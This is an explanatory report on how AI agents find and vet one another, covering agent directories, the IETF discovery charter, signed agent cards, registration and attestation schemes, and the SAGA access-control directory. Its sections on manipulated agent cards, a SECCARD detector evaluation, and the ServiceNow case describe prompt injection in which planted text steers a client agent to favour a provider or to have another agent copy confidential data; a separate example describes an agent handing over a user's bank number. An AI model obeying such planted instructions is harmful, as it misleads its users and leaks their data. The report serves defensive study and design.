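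Hashes also make it harder to tell whether a record is current. When Birch edits its record, the new version gets a new identifier, and copies of the old version can remain on other servers and still match their hash. Records can link to earlier versions, but an old record can't link to a version that didn't exist when Birch wrote it.

Search speed depends on where copies of agents' records are kept. Servers that fetch records only on request save storage but respond more slowly, and an attacker can tie them up with requests for agents that don't exist. Keeping copies of popular records makes responses faster, but administrators have to decide which records are worth storing, and a small freight firm's might not be included.

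Jimenez and colleagues judge AGNTCY's directory the most complete federated directory in their survey. They also report that A2A and MCP don't use its record format, and that it doesn't directly index A2A agent cards. AGNTCY partly addresses these gaps by presenting its directory as a layer underneath ARD. Providers would publish records to the directory, and clients would read them as ARD entries.

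Version 1.5 of the software includes what the project calls a reference implementation of ARD, but in June 2026 it lacked the ARD search request. Clients could list the agents through ARD but could run ranked searches only through a separate MCP server. ARD requires the search request, which is the part Alder would need most, and makes the listing optional. The directory's own draft expired in August 2026.

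### The MCP Registry and vendors' catalogues

A central catalogue avoids most of these mechanisms. The MCP Registry is a hosted list of publicly available MCP servers. A publisher must prove that it controls the name it lists under, using a GitHub account, a DNS record or a file on its website. Jimenez and colleagues note that the registry lists only MCP servers, so Birch would have to offer its booking service over MCP as well as A2A to appear there.

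They also describe an A2A Registry, a curated website that periodically checks whether its listed agents respond. As of July 2026 it had no interface for software to query, so Alder's agent could not use it to find carriers, though Alder's employees could do so by browsing the site.

The large cloud companies also run catalogues. Some, such as Google Cloud's, list the agents inside one customer's own systems. Others, such as the agent section of Amazon's AWS Marketplace, are shops where outside firms sell agents. Unlike the operators of the open designs, the cloud company running a shop already has contracts with both buyer and seller, so it can handle billing and remove a bad seller. It also earns money from each sale, so it has a stronger reason to keep the catalogue going than UDDI's operators had. But Alder will find Birch there only if Birch has joined the same shop, and the cloud company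 decides who may join and how results are ranked.

### What does Alder gain or give up with each design?

The table compares the designs from Alder's point of view.

| Design | Who controls an entry | Can Alder find an unfamiliar provider? | Freshness | Who can see the query | If an operator fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent card at a fixed address | The provider | No | Current at each download | The provider and Alder's DNS resolver | Only that provider becomes unreachable |
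| DNS-AID | The provider | No | As old as the stored DNS copy | Alder's DNS resolver, and onlookers if the query is unencrypted | Only that provider is affected, once stored copies run out |
| ARD | The provider writes it and the search service ranks it | Yes, if a service has crawled it | Depends on the last crawl | The search service and any others it asks | Alder has to use another search service |
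| AGNTCY directory | The provider writes it and server administrators decide what to copy | Yes, by listed skill or industry | Old versions can persist | The servers that handle the lookup | Other servers continue, but records without copies are lost |
| MCP Registry and vendors' catalogues | The provider submits it and the operator can refuse or remove it | Yes, among listed providers | Depends on providers' updates and operators' checks | The operator | The whole catalogue becomes unavailable |

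Alder can find an unfamiliar provider only if somebody else has gathered the entries. Whoever runs the lookup sees at least part of what Alder is looking for, and an operator that ranks the results also influences who gets the order. Designs that avoid such an intermediary require Alder to already have a name or a domain.

Alder can use different designs at different stages. It could search ARD or a vendor's catalogue once to find carriers, then check Birch, agree terms and save Birch's domain. For later shipments, its agent would go straight to Birch's DNS record or agent card. Mozley and colleagues expect clients to work roughly this way, with one resource-intensive search followed by many lightweight lookups. The search operator would then learn about Alder's first shipment to Oslo but not later ones.

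### What the IETF has agreed to standardise

The IETF decided in October 2026 to standardise agent discovery between parties that already know each other, but not open search. Its new working group is called Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN).

Engineers who met in Vienna on 21 July to discuss forming the group disagreed mainly about its scope. According to the IETF minutes (2026), Jonathan Rosenberg wanted to exclude discovery across the whole internet as "unsolvable", and Eric Rescorla called it implausible. Stephen Farrell doubted that DNS could answer a request such as finding an MRI scan. Ted Hardie warned that the group had an ontology problem, meaning that people would first have to agree on words for what agents do, and advised the group not to try to solve it. Sycara and colleagues had the same problem with the word "container" a generation earlier.

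Others at the meeting thought a narrow scope would miss the important problems. Muhammad Usama Sardar argued that a client searching at internet scale will meet malicious agents, so the group should deal with trust as well. Rescorla complained that the plan covered only an easy problem that seemed to fit DNS. Jari Arkko proposed a compromise: the group would handle discovery from a known and trusted party and leave out strangers.

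The result is close to Arkko's proposal. The IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), the charter that took effect on 22 October, names three settings in which a client should be able to discover agents:

- on a local network, such as all the agents in a shop
- within an organisation, such as all the agents available to its employees
- between cooperating parties that have a trust relationship, such as all the agents that example.org offers its customers or members

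In each setting, the client will receive only minimal public information, such as the agent's type, how to reach it, the protocol it uses and the services it offers. The group must also protect that information against alteration in transit. It will consider DNS and the local version of DNS that printers use, but it has not committed to DNS-AID, Verisign's records or any other draft.

The charter rules out open-ended search, matching by meaning, ranking and selection. It also leaves out detailed catalogues of capabilities, indexing the wider internet, managing agents' identities, and methods for evaluating trust. A later charter or another group may take these up.

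If Alder is already Birch's customer, a DAWN standard would cover the whole search. Alder's agent would query birch.example for Birch's agents in a format that every supplier shares, so it would no longer need different code for each supplier. If Alder has never dealt with a carrier to Oslo, the standard would help only after some other service had supplied a carrier's name.

Leaving out ranking is reasonable. The web has no standard for ranking search results either, and competing search engines have done well without one. Leaving out the description of capabilities is harder to justify. Jimenez and colleagues found that every approach has its own format and that nobody has published a common format or a way to translate between them. Until then, a search service has to interpret each format separately, and Birch may have to describe the same booking agent several times to be visible everywhere.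 ARD's shared catalogue format could fill this gap if enough search services adopt it, though it leaves the contents of each card to the protocol behind that card.

Two other gaps would remain even if everyone adopted ARD. A provider that publishes its description at a fixed address still has no standard way to tell clients when its capabilities change. And no standard connects the name a DNS lookup returns to the evidence Alder would need before trusting the agent behind that name with an order.

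## How can a client tell whether a listing is genuine and its claims true?

Suppose a search returns an agent card for a booking agent at birch.example. The card claims that Birch wrote it, that the agent can book dangerous goods to Oslo, and that the agent will handle Alder's order as described. These claims about authorship, ability and behaviour need different evidence. Cryptography can provide strong evidence of authorship. Somebody has to test the agent to confirm its ability. No listing can establish how the agent will behave in the future.

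### Signed agent cards

If Alder's agent downloads the card directly from birch.example, TLS already shows that it came from a server for that domain. TLS helps less when a search service or directory supplies a copy, because the connection then authenticates only the intermediary. The agent can check a signature on the card itself wherever the copy came from.

A2A has had a field for signatures since version 0.3, and version 1.0 fixed the exact procedure. Two programs can write the same card with the fields in a different order or with extra spaces, and either difference would break a signature. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* therefore makes both sides convert the card to one standard form:

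1. Birch's software leaves out the signature field and certain fields that still have their default values.
2. It sorts the remaining fields and removes unnecessary spaces.
3. It signs the result with Birch's private key. It then adds the signature to the card, along with the key's identifier and, optionally, a web address for the matching public key.
4. Alder's agent obtains the public key, converts the card it received to the same form and checks the signature.

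The web address in step 3 is a weak point. An impostor can alter Birch's card, sign it with a different key and insert that key's address, and the signature will pass the check. Alder's agent has to confirm that the key's address belongs to birch.example, or use a copy of Birch's key that it saved earlier. The specification allows clients to keep a store of trusted keys but doesn't require one.

Signing is also optional, and the specification only recommends that clients verify a signature before trusting a card. In AG2, a toolkit for building agents, developers have to switch on signing and verification separately. AG2's *Card Signing* warns that somebody who tampers with a card can change the address, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities the agent lacks. Ghumare adds that even after a successful check, the client must still decide whether to give work to the organisation that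 holds the key.

### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) adds an outside witness to the publisher's own signature. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, give each agent a name made up of a version number and a domain, such as ans://v1.0.0.booking.birch.example. An organisation called a registration authority checks the applicant and records the result. For Birch, registration would work like this:

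1. **Application.** Birch submits the domain, the version, at least one address for the agent and a request for an identity certificate.
2. **Proof of domain control.** The authority sets a challenge that Birch can meet only by placing a particular value in its DNS records or on its web server.
3. **Two certificates.** A public certificate authority certifies booking.birch.example, as it would for any website. A private one certifies the full name, including the version. The second certificate is necessary because industry rules forbid public authorities to put this kind of name in a server certificate.
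4. **Log entry.** The authority signs a record of the registration and submits it to a transparency log, a public list that accepts new entries but no edits or deletions.
5. **DNS records.** Birch publishes records that point to its agent card and to the log entry.

The log's operator could still try to alter an old entry, so the design makes tampering detectable. Software hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. The operator signs the root, which would change if any entry changed. To prove that Birch's entry is among *n* entries, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and Alder's agent recomputes the root and compares it with the signed one. The proof needs about log₂ *n* hashes, which is about 30 for a billion entries.

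Alder chooses among three levels of checking. "Bronze" is the ordinary certificate check. "Silver" also compares the certificate with a fingerprint in Birch's DNS records, which DNSSEC must protect. "Gold" also checks the log. If the log is unreachable and Birch's card doesn't include a stored proof, Alder's agent falls back to Silver and notes the downgrade. An attacker who can block access to the log could therefore weaken the check.

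A successful Gold check shows that whoever controlled booking.birch.example registered version 1.0.0 with a particular certificate, and that the log still contains the record. It doesn't show that the domain belongs to the freight firm that Alder has in mind. The owner of a look-alike domain such as birch-freight.example can also complete the authority's challenge, and will then pass the Gold check with two valid certificates and an accurate log entry.

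Courtney and colleagues open with a similar case, in which a payment agent is about to send $50,000 to a look-alike of a supplier's invoicing agent. Their remedies are optional. A company can get a certificate that names the organisation as well as the domain, or register its Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for a registered company. The code helps only if somebody checks that the applicant is entitled to use it. If Alder already knows Birch, a simpler defence is to take the domain from a contract or an old invoice instead of a search result.

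The version number has a similar limitation. Birch is supposed to register a new version whenever its software changes, but it could replace the model behind the agent without doing so. Courtney and colleagues describe a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model while the certificate stays valid. Monitoring services compare the published card and DNS records with the log, but they cannot detect what software is running, and the draft leaves proof of that to future work.

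When the Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 23 June that it intended to launch ANS, it said users would be able to verify an agent's permissions and whether its code had changed. However, in the April draft, a separate token carries the user's permission, and the code check doesn't exist yet.

The announcement includes statements of support from Cloudflare, Salesforce, Cisco, Infoblox and GoDaddy. GoDaddy sells domain names and has a commercial interest in the design. GoDaddy's *Building Trust at Internet Scale* (2025), which describes an early trial version, lists registration services and a commission-based marketplace among the businesses the company is building around ANS.

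Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, also combine two certificates with a transparency log. Several of them work for China's national internet registry. Their design adds a central root that approves the registries and can announce that one has turned malicious. Their prototype registered an agent in 58 milliseconds on average and answered a search in 25. Such infrastructure can evidently be fast, but these times don't measure how well it keeps out impostors. Both designs also depend on honest operators, a problem the next section discusses.

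### Attestations of what an agent can do

Birch's signature under "carries dangerous goods" proves only that Birch made the claim. An attestation is a signed statement from someone else. In *Beyond DNS*, Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) design a directory called NANDA around such statements. Its central index holds a record of at most 120 bytes for each agent. The record points to a longer document, called AgentFacts, that lists the agent's addresses and abilities, with the evidence for them.

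The evidence consists of verifiable credentials, a standard format for signed claims. For example, a freight association might test Birch's agent on dangerous-goods bookings and sign a statement that the agent passed. Birch adds the statement to its AgentFacts. Alder's agent checks that the signature is valid, that the association hasn't revoked the statement, and that Alder accepts the association as an issuer. Alder can also require more, such as two independent audits.

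Raskar and colleagues contrast this with A2A cards, in which providers describe themselves. A2A cards can now be signed, but the provider normally signs its own description, so the contrast still holds. The two formats are compatible, and Birch could put its existing card inside an AgentFacts document.

An attestation is only as trustworthy as its issuer. One version of the AgentFacts format lets a provider certify itself, so Alder's agent has to check who signed a claim as well as whether the signature is valid. ANS has a similar optional document. In the sample in its draft, an outside auditor vouches for the agent's security controls, while the provider vouches for its own list of software components. Courtney and colleagues leave the accreditation of issuers to future work. Birch would probably pay for its own audit, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

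Attestations also go out of date. The audit in the ANS sample is valid for a year, during which Birch might change its agent many times. Raskar and colleagues propose credentials that last less than five minutes, so that an issuer can withdraw one almost at once. But a fresh credential shows only that the issuer still vouches for the agent, not that anyone has tested it again.

### What do public agent cards contain?

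In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) requested agent cards from 36.1 million domains taken from a March 2026 index of the web. They found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. The true number is probably higher, because a probe of registered domains can miss a card at a longer name such as booking.birch.example. Their validator also required every mandatory field of A2A version 1.0, including a list of addresses that cards in the older format lack.

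Two people independently labelled each card as benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 of the 310, and all ten disagreements were between benign and suspicious. After discussion, they labelled 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious. They judged only the text, so a fraudster's card would be labelled benign if its text looked ordinary.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort the possible manipulations into three families:

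- **Manipulating selection.** The card contains instructions to the client's model, unsupported performance figures, or text aimed at the software that checks cards.
- **Misrepresenting abilities.** The card advertises skills the agent doesn't have, skills that have nothing to do with its stated purpose, or skills that are harmless separately but dangerous together.
- **Evading detection.** The card disguises its text with look-alike characters, buries it in padding, gives a deceptive address, or leaves out or contradicts information a checker needs.

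The otherwise ordinary marketing copy on one real card, for a cryptocurrency agent, included a sentence instructing readers to recommend that agent above others. The line between advertising and manipulation is unclear, which may be why the annotators disagreed only about suspicious cards.

### How well can software spot a manipulated card?

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built SECCARD, which examines a card before the client's model uses it. One of its three parts checks that the required fields are present and discards anything that isn't a valid card. Another applies fixed rules to the text, adding points for signs such as hidden characters, superlatives or a skill that doesn't fit the agent's description. It labels a card suspicious at 3 points and malicious at 8. The rules are predictable and immune to prompt injection, but they can't detect what a sentence is meant to do.

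A separate language model, the judge, assesses what the card's text means. It has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates it can cause only a wrong verdict. The judge reads only the first 6 kilobytes of the relevant fields, which covers over 95% of the real cards completely. An attacker could put instructions after that point, but the rules still scan the whole card and flag unusually long descriptions.

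Most of the evaluation tests the judge alone. The real collection has only 28 untrusted cards (the 27 suspicious and 1 malicious), which makes it a small test of detection, so Guirao Aguilera and colleagues took 60 benign cards and made ten altered copies of each, one for every type of attack in their list. The method comes from A2ASecBench, a 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues. Each copy differs from its original by one planted attack, so the originals serve as a control group.

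The table gives results for nine judges. Recall is the share of untrusted cards that a judge catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign cards that it wrongly flags. The fourth column is calculated from the precision that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues report.

| Judge | Recall, real cards | False-positive rate, real cards | Share of alarms that are false, real cards | Recall, planted attacks | False-positive rate, 60 originals |
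|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 36% | 97.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 73% | 91.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 67% | 86.3% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 28.4% | 74% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0% | 45.7% | 82% | 88.0% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 8% | 68.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 96.4% | 44.0% | 82% | 64.2% | 26.7% |
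| Phi-4 | 100.0% | 46.5% | 82% | 56.8% | 26.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 61% | 33.7% | 5.0% |

About 36% of GPT-5.5's alarms on the real cards are false. It correctly flags 25 of the 28 untrusted cards (89.3%) but also flags about 14 of the 282 benign ones (5.0%), for a total of about 39 alarms. The annotators called only one card malicious, so at most one of those alarms points to a clear attack.

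The proportion gets worse as bad cards become rarer. If a share *p* of all cards is untrusted, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then:

share of alarms that are false = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *r p*)

If only 1% of 10,000 cards were untrusted, the same judge would catch 89 of the 100 bad cards and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so 85% of the flagged cards would be good. Staff at Alder could review 39 flagged cards in a day or two. If Alder's agent rejected flagged cards automatically, it would turn away one honest carrier in twenty, and those carriers might never find out why.

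The best judge depends on the test. On the real cards, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made 7 mistakes, missing 5 and wrongly flagging 2, while GPT-5.5 made about 17. But Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed almost a third of the planted attacks, compared with 3% for GPT-5.5. A buyer that expects deliberate attacks should give more weight to the results on planted attacks, which makes GPT-5.5 the better choice of the two. On another 260 invented cards, recall ranged from 92.3% for GPT-5.5 to 25.8% for Mistral Nemo.

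The false-positive rates on the full set of 282 benign cards are a safer guide than the low rates in the last column. GPT-5.5's 1.7% is a single card out of 60. The 60 originals were a random sample of the full set, so each judge should have flagged a similar share of both. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 45.7% of the full set but only 15.0% of the sample, a gap far too large to be chance. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite show the same pattern, so something probably differed between the two tests.

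### Does a manipulated card win the order?

The SECCARD study measures whether a checker notices a bad card, not whether the card would have fooled a client. According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, A2ASecBench tests whether A2A systems withstand six classes of attack. Two of these use the card: spoofing, in which a false card passes for a real one, and capability cloaking, which misrepresents what an agent does. They also cite a controlled experiment by Deshmukh and colleagues in which altered cards redirected client agents to an attacker's address. There is little evidence of how often this attack succeeds against companies' own agents.

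Clients can also choose badly even when nobody has tampered with a card. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, released in November 2025, is a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay for an offer. The initial experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as restaurants and building contractors. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, so a fast reply had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better one. Some models also fell for invented credentials or planted instructions, while others largely resisted them.

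Those models are a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. Still, a verified card wouldn't have prevented the preference for the first offer. Alder can reduce that preference with ordinary software that collects offers until a deadline and shows them to the model together, in random order. The same software could reject any offer above €2,000 before the model reads it.

### What could show how an agent will behave?

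Even if Birch's card is authentic and an honest auditor has confirmed the agent's abilities, the agent could still lose the order or share Alder's data, because a listing describes an agent before the work begins. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that a provider with a benign card can behave badly once it has the task, and they suggest monitoring its conduct from then on. The provider's replies might even carry prompt injection aimed at Alder's agent, a risk covered in a later section.

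Alder can test the agent before relying on it. For example, Alder might request a quote for a load that Birch's card excludes and see whether the agent refuses, or place one small order and compare the result with the description. These tests catch incompetence better than dishonesty, because a dishonest provider can recognise a new customer's trial order and take special care with it.

A long record is harder to fake than one good trial, but it takes many bookings to show that failures are rare. If an agent fails on a share *p* of bookings, the chance that *n* bookings in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after 300 successful bookings, a failure rate of up to 1% is still plausible. The calculation assumes that the agent hasn't changed. If Birch installs a new model after booking 300, Alder knows much less about booking 301.

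Alder alone may never place 300 orders with Birch, so it would need other customers' experience. Developers seem to have valued this kind of evidence in ProgrammableWeb's catalogue. ANS leaves room for competing services that would combine audits with records of completed transactions, payments and disputes into signed scores. The April draft defers the scoring method to a separate specification. *TessIndex* (2026), a rival proposal, describes a similar gap in NANDA, which doesn't fully define how to combine reputations or record verified tasks.

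Any such service has to decide what a reputation belongs to. In ANS it can belong to the domain, so Birch keeps its record when it fixes a bug and registers a new version. But a completely new model then also inherits the old one's reputation. If each version started with no reputation, Birch would have a reason to postpone repairs or leave them unregistered.

A fraudster might also buy a domain for its good reputation. The registration authority therefore repeats the domain check at each renewal and new version, while a monitoring service watches the public record of who owns the domain. If control has changed, the authority must revoke the old registration. A fraudster with a bad record can also start again under a new domain. Linking scores to a verified Legal Entity Identifier would make that harder, since setting up a new company takes more effort than buying a new domain.

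Fake customers could also inflate a score, unless the service counts only transactions it can confirm with a bank or another outside party. A dishonest carrier can still build a real record by delivering a hundred cheap parcels on time, and then disappear with one valuable load. Alder can make this less profitable by raising the value of its orders gradually and paying part of the price only on delivery.

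## Can a directory control who sees and contacts an agent?

If Birch publishes its booking agent's address, anyone can send the agent messages, including prompt injection. With the open directories described earlier, Birch's own server has to turn away unwanted callers. A directory can instead give the address only to callers that Birch permits. In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) describe and test such a directory. They designed it for agents on people's own devices, such as calendar assistants, but the same steps would work for Alder and Birch.

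### How does SAGA admit a caller?

Every agent in SAGA must belong to a person. A Birch employee opens an account with the directory, which Syros and colleagues call the Provider, using an email address such as dispatch@birch.example and a passphrase. The employee also creates a pair of signing keys, and an outside certificate authority certifies the public one. An outside identity service confirms that the applicant is human, because an agent could otherwise register copies of itself without anyone knowing.

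The employee then registers the booking agent. Its identifier is the email address followed by a name, as in dispatch@birch.example:booking, and its record includes its network address. The agent needs a key pair for TLS, a long-term key pair for access control and a batch of one-time key pairs. The agent keeps the private keys, and the directory receives the public ones. The employee signs the record and every one-time key so that a caller can detect a substituted record or key. The directory checks these signatures and then signs the record too. The agent can later show the directory's signature to prove that it has registered.

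Birch also submits a contact policy, a list of rules that each pair a pattern of identifiers with a budget of one-time keys. It might allot 10 keys to buying@alder.example:purchasing and 3 to any other agent at alder.example. If several rules match a caller, the most specific one applies, so the purchasing agent gets 10. A caller that matches no rule gets no keys, and a budget of −1 blocks a caller. Broad patterns are risky because the directory counts each caller's keys separately. An intruder who took over an Alder employee's account could register several new agents, each with its own 3 keys.

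To make contact, Alder's agent sends the directory the identifier of Birch's agent. The directory checks the policy and the remaining budget. If both allow contact, it returns the address, the certificates and a one-time key, and deducts that key from the budget. Alder's agent has to know the identifier in advance, so SAGA can't help it find an unfamiliar carrier.

Alder's agent connects to Birch's agent over TLS, and each checks the other's certificate. Alder's agent presents the one-time key and the directory's signature on its own record. The two agents then use a Diffie–Hellman key exchange to compute the same secret without sending it. Both know a large prime *p* and a number *g*. Birch's private one-time key is a number *s*, and the matching public key is *g*ˢ mod *p*, the remainder after dividing *g*ˢ by *p*. Alder's private access key is a number *a*, with the public key *g*ᵃ mod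 *p*. Alder's agent raises Birch's public key to the power *a*, Birch's agent raises Alder's to the power *s*, and both get *g*ᵃˢ mod *p*. Someone who knows only the public keys cannot practically compute that number.

Birch's agent derives an encryption key from the shared secret and uses it to encrypt an access token. The token contains a random number, its issue and expiry times, the maximum number of requests, and Alder's public access key. Alder's agent attaches the token to every request, and Birch's agent checks that the token belongs to this caller, hasn't expired and has requests left. A thief who copies the token can use it only if they also copy Alder's private keys. The directory takes no part in these messages. When the token runs out, Alder's agent has to return to the directory for another one-time key.

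### How much could a compromised agent do?

Suppose Birch gives Alder's agent 10 one-time keys, and each resulting token allows 50 requests within one hour. An attacker who takes over Alder's agent before it has used any keys can make at most 10 × 50 = 500 requests. The one-hour limit doesn't lower that total, because the attacker can send 50 requests within seconds and fetch the next key. But it does reduce how many requests honest customers can make if they call rarely. If Alder's agent sends one request every two hours, each token expires after a single use, so the 10 keys allow only 10 requests.

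If Birch notices something odd and sets Alder's budget to −1, the directory issues no more keys, but the attacker's current token still works until its 50 requests are used or its hour is up. Syros and colleagues write at one point that removing an agent from the contact policy also ends its token, but the checks they specify for each request don't include the policy.

The attacker may also have collected all the keys before Birch's block. The directory hands out one key per query, but the published steps don't require it to wait until the caller has used the previous key. All 500 requests could then still go through despite the block. Birch can close both gaps by also telling its own agent to refuse Alder's.

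SAGA counts requests without examining them, so each of the 500 could be a €2,000 booking unless Birch also limits what a visitor may do (covered in a later section). A permitted caller can also ask for more than it should. In an example from *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), a malicious agent asked another agent for its user's travel expenses and, in the same message, for the user's bank account number "for reimbursement". The other agent sent both. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) list defence against prompt injection as outside SAGA's goals in their slides for the NDSS security conference.

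### What does SAGA cost to run?

Syros and colleagues attacked their own system, SAGA, with eight kinds of malicious agent. It rejected seven, including agents with expired tokens, stolen tokens or copied registration records. The eighth had a valid token and could communicate until it reached the token's limits.

They also gave pairs of honest agents three tasks: arranging a meeting from two calendars, compiling an expense report from two inboxes, and writing a blog post together. The agents completed all three. One agent was in Asia, the other was in Europe, and the directory was on the US west coast. Each token allowed 10 requests. SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each task, or about 0.3% of the total time for the meeting, 0.6% for the expense report and less than 0.1% for the blog post.

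Those shares are small partly because the models were slow. When Laws and colleagues ran the same kinds of task with newer models and a directory spread over several machines, SAGA took 0.323 seconds, or 3.5% of the time needed to arrange a meeting. That is still a minor delay for a freight booking.

The overhead depends mainly on how often agents return to the directory. If a token allows *Q* requests, an agent that sends *m* requests must visit the directory *m*/*Q* times, rounded up. To send 500 requests, Alder must visit 10 times if each token allows 50 requests, or 100 times if each allows 5. Lowering the limit reduces the number of requests a thief can make with a stolen token, but makes honest agents wait for new tokens more often.

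By the time of the conference, Syros and colleagues had used two protocol-checking programs to prove that outsiders on the network can't impersonate agents or read their messages. They also reported that the directory could support about 270 million agents when split into seven parts. That capacity depends on long-lived tokens, because agents with shorter-lived tokens contact the directory more often.

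### What if the directory's operator is dishonest?

Syros and colleagues assume that the operator may watch who contacts whom but will enforce every policy faithfully. Laws and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SAGA, drop the second part of that assumption. They suppose that an attacker controls some of the directory's software or its database, and they carried out 16 attacks on a working copy. The attacks fall into six categories:

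- Blocking registration: the directory discards or corrupts a new user's details. The lockout can be permanent, because the damaged record occupies the only identity that person may have.
- Admitting unidentified users: the directory skips the identity check, so nobody can trace an agent's actions to a person.
- Leaking private data: the directory copies email addresses and passwords.
- Obstructing management: Birch asks to revoke an agent, and the directory reports success without doing it.
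- Allowing forbidden contact: the directory ignores Birch's policy, or gives a caller all of Birch's one-time keys at once.
- Preventing permitted contact: the directory deletes Birch's keys or uses up Alder's budget.

A rival carrier might pay for the last of these. Birch would find it hard to notice, because it has no record of orders it never receives.

Laws and colleagues' strongest defence is full replication, in which several machines must agree before any change takes effect. To withstand *f* dishonest machines, the directory needs at least 3*f* + 1 machines in total, so it needs four to withstand one. With *n* machines, it can't wait for more than *n* − *f* answers, because the dishonest ones may stay silent. Up to *f* of those answers may still be false, so the honest answers are sure to outnumber the false ones only if *n* − 2*f* is greater than *f*, which means *n* must be greater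 than 3*f*.

Replication cut the number of contact requests the directory could handle to about 1% of the original. The effect on a single caller was much smaller, with the directory's part of a task taking 2.5 seconds instead of 0.3. The tests replicated only the database, so replicating the software that applies the policies would slow the directory further. Replication protects Birch from the company behind the directory only if independent organisations run the machines, because a company that owns all four can make them give the same false answer.

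A separate monitoring program compares the directory's replies with the changes in its database. If the directory confirms to Birch that it has revoked an agent, but no such change appears within 100 milliseconds, the program raises an alarm. It detected every attack in the test, but only after the attack had happened, when a forbidden caller might already have Birch's address. With monitoring, throughput stayed at about 95% of the original. The cloud company that hosts the directory would run the monitoring program, so Birch has to trust that company instead.

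Users can audit the directory without help from the operator or its host. They send it test requests with known correct answers, for example by registering two agents that may not contact each other and then trying to connect them. When such tests made up a quarter of the traffic, throughput was about 85% of the original. If the directory mishandles a share *α* of requests, and every mishandled test reveals the problem, then *k* tests detect it with probability 1 − (1 − *α*)ᵏ. Laws and colleagues' auditor runs 16 tests a minute. In one minute, it would almost certainly detect a directory that mishandles 30% of requests, but would have only a 15% chance of detecting one that mishandles 1%.

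This calculation assumes that the directory's operator cheats everyone at the same rate. One who sabotages only Birch would pass every test that other users run on their own agents. To detect this, Birch would have to test whether callers can reach its booking agent, using an account that the operator can't link to Birch.

Laws and colleagues also combine the defences by putting the most sensitive agents in a fully replicated part of the directory and monitoring the rest. When one part in ten was replicated, the average delay was about twice that of ordinary SAGA. None of the defences stops the directory from leaking data, and replication may make leaks more likely because more machines hold a copy of the data.

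### Showing different callers different details

A directory can also show part of a listing to everyone and the rest only to some callers. The A2A Project suggests that a directory could return a limited card to the public and a fuller one to a partner that has logged in. Birch might publish that it carries freight to Norway but show the skill for booking dangerous goods only to existing customers.

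Hiding fields would break an ordinary signature on the card. *SD Agent*, an IETF proposal from individual contributors, avoids this with selective disclosure. The issuer combines each field with a random number, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. The directory reveals only some fields, along with their random numbers, and the client recomputes those hashes and checks them against the signed list. The random numbers stop a client from identifying hidden fields by hashing likely guesses. The February 2026 version lets the issuer define contexts such as "public" and "internal", each with its own set of visible fields. A successor draft has since replaced it.

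*OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) proposes limits on directories as well as callers. A directory approved only for manufacturing agents could not list medical ones, even if it had their descriptions.

Some commercial products already let companies control which agents are visible. Microsoft let administrators sort agents into collections so that, for example, only agents in the human resources collection could discover one another. Its documentation compares access rules to "who can enter the room" and collections to who can be seen. In August 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, released AWS Agent Registry, a private catalogue of agents, tools and MCP servers (AWS, 2026). Each customer decides who may search the catalogue and whether records need approval before they appear, according to AWS's *Concepts and terminology*.

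*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) reports a test in which searches of the AWS catalogue left out draft and retired agents. But a client that saved a retired agent's address earlier may still be able to call it, so somebody also has to shut the agent down or withdraw the client's permission. The paper's conclusion that the catalogue enforces retirement in practice therefore goes too far.

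Letting agents discover each other by default can be dangerous even when they all belong to the same company. In ServiceNow's software, which companies use to handle support requests, agents could by default discover others on the same team, and the software automatically teamed agents that served the same chat channel. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that a researcher at the security firm AppOmni had found a way to exploit these defaults. As AppOmni describes it, a user with few permissions planted instructions in a support ticket. When an administrator had a harmless agent process the ticket, that agent called on a more powerful one, which copied confidential text to where the first user could read it.

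ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The agents acted with the administrator's permissions, so ordinary access checks didn't stop them. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were working as intended, and clarified its documentation. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for such agents, so it benefits from publicity about the problem, but ServiceNow's reply supports AppOmni's account of the defaults. AppOmni recommends separate teams for separate tasks, which would have kept the first agent from finding the second. It also recommends human approval before an agent uses a powerful tool.

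### Is one gatekeeper worth the risk?

The operator of a SAGA directory that served a whole industry would learn a lot about its members' business. It couldn't read their messages, but each time Alder requested a key to contact Birch, it would see that the two were dealing with each other, and when. Longer-lived tokens would reveal less because agents would request fewer keys, but a thief could use a stolen token for longer. NANDA, as Singh and colleagues describe it, can avoid part of this exposure by letting someone other than the index's operator host an agent's description, so the operator doesn't have to see what the client reads.

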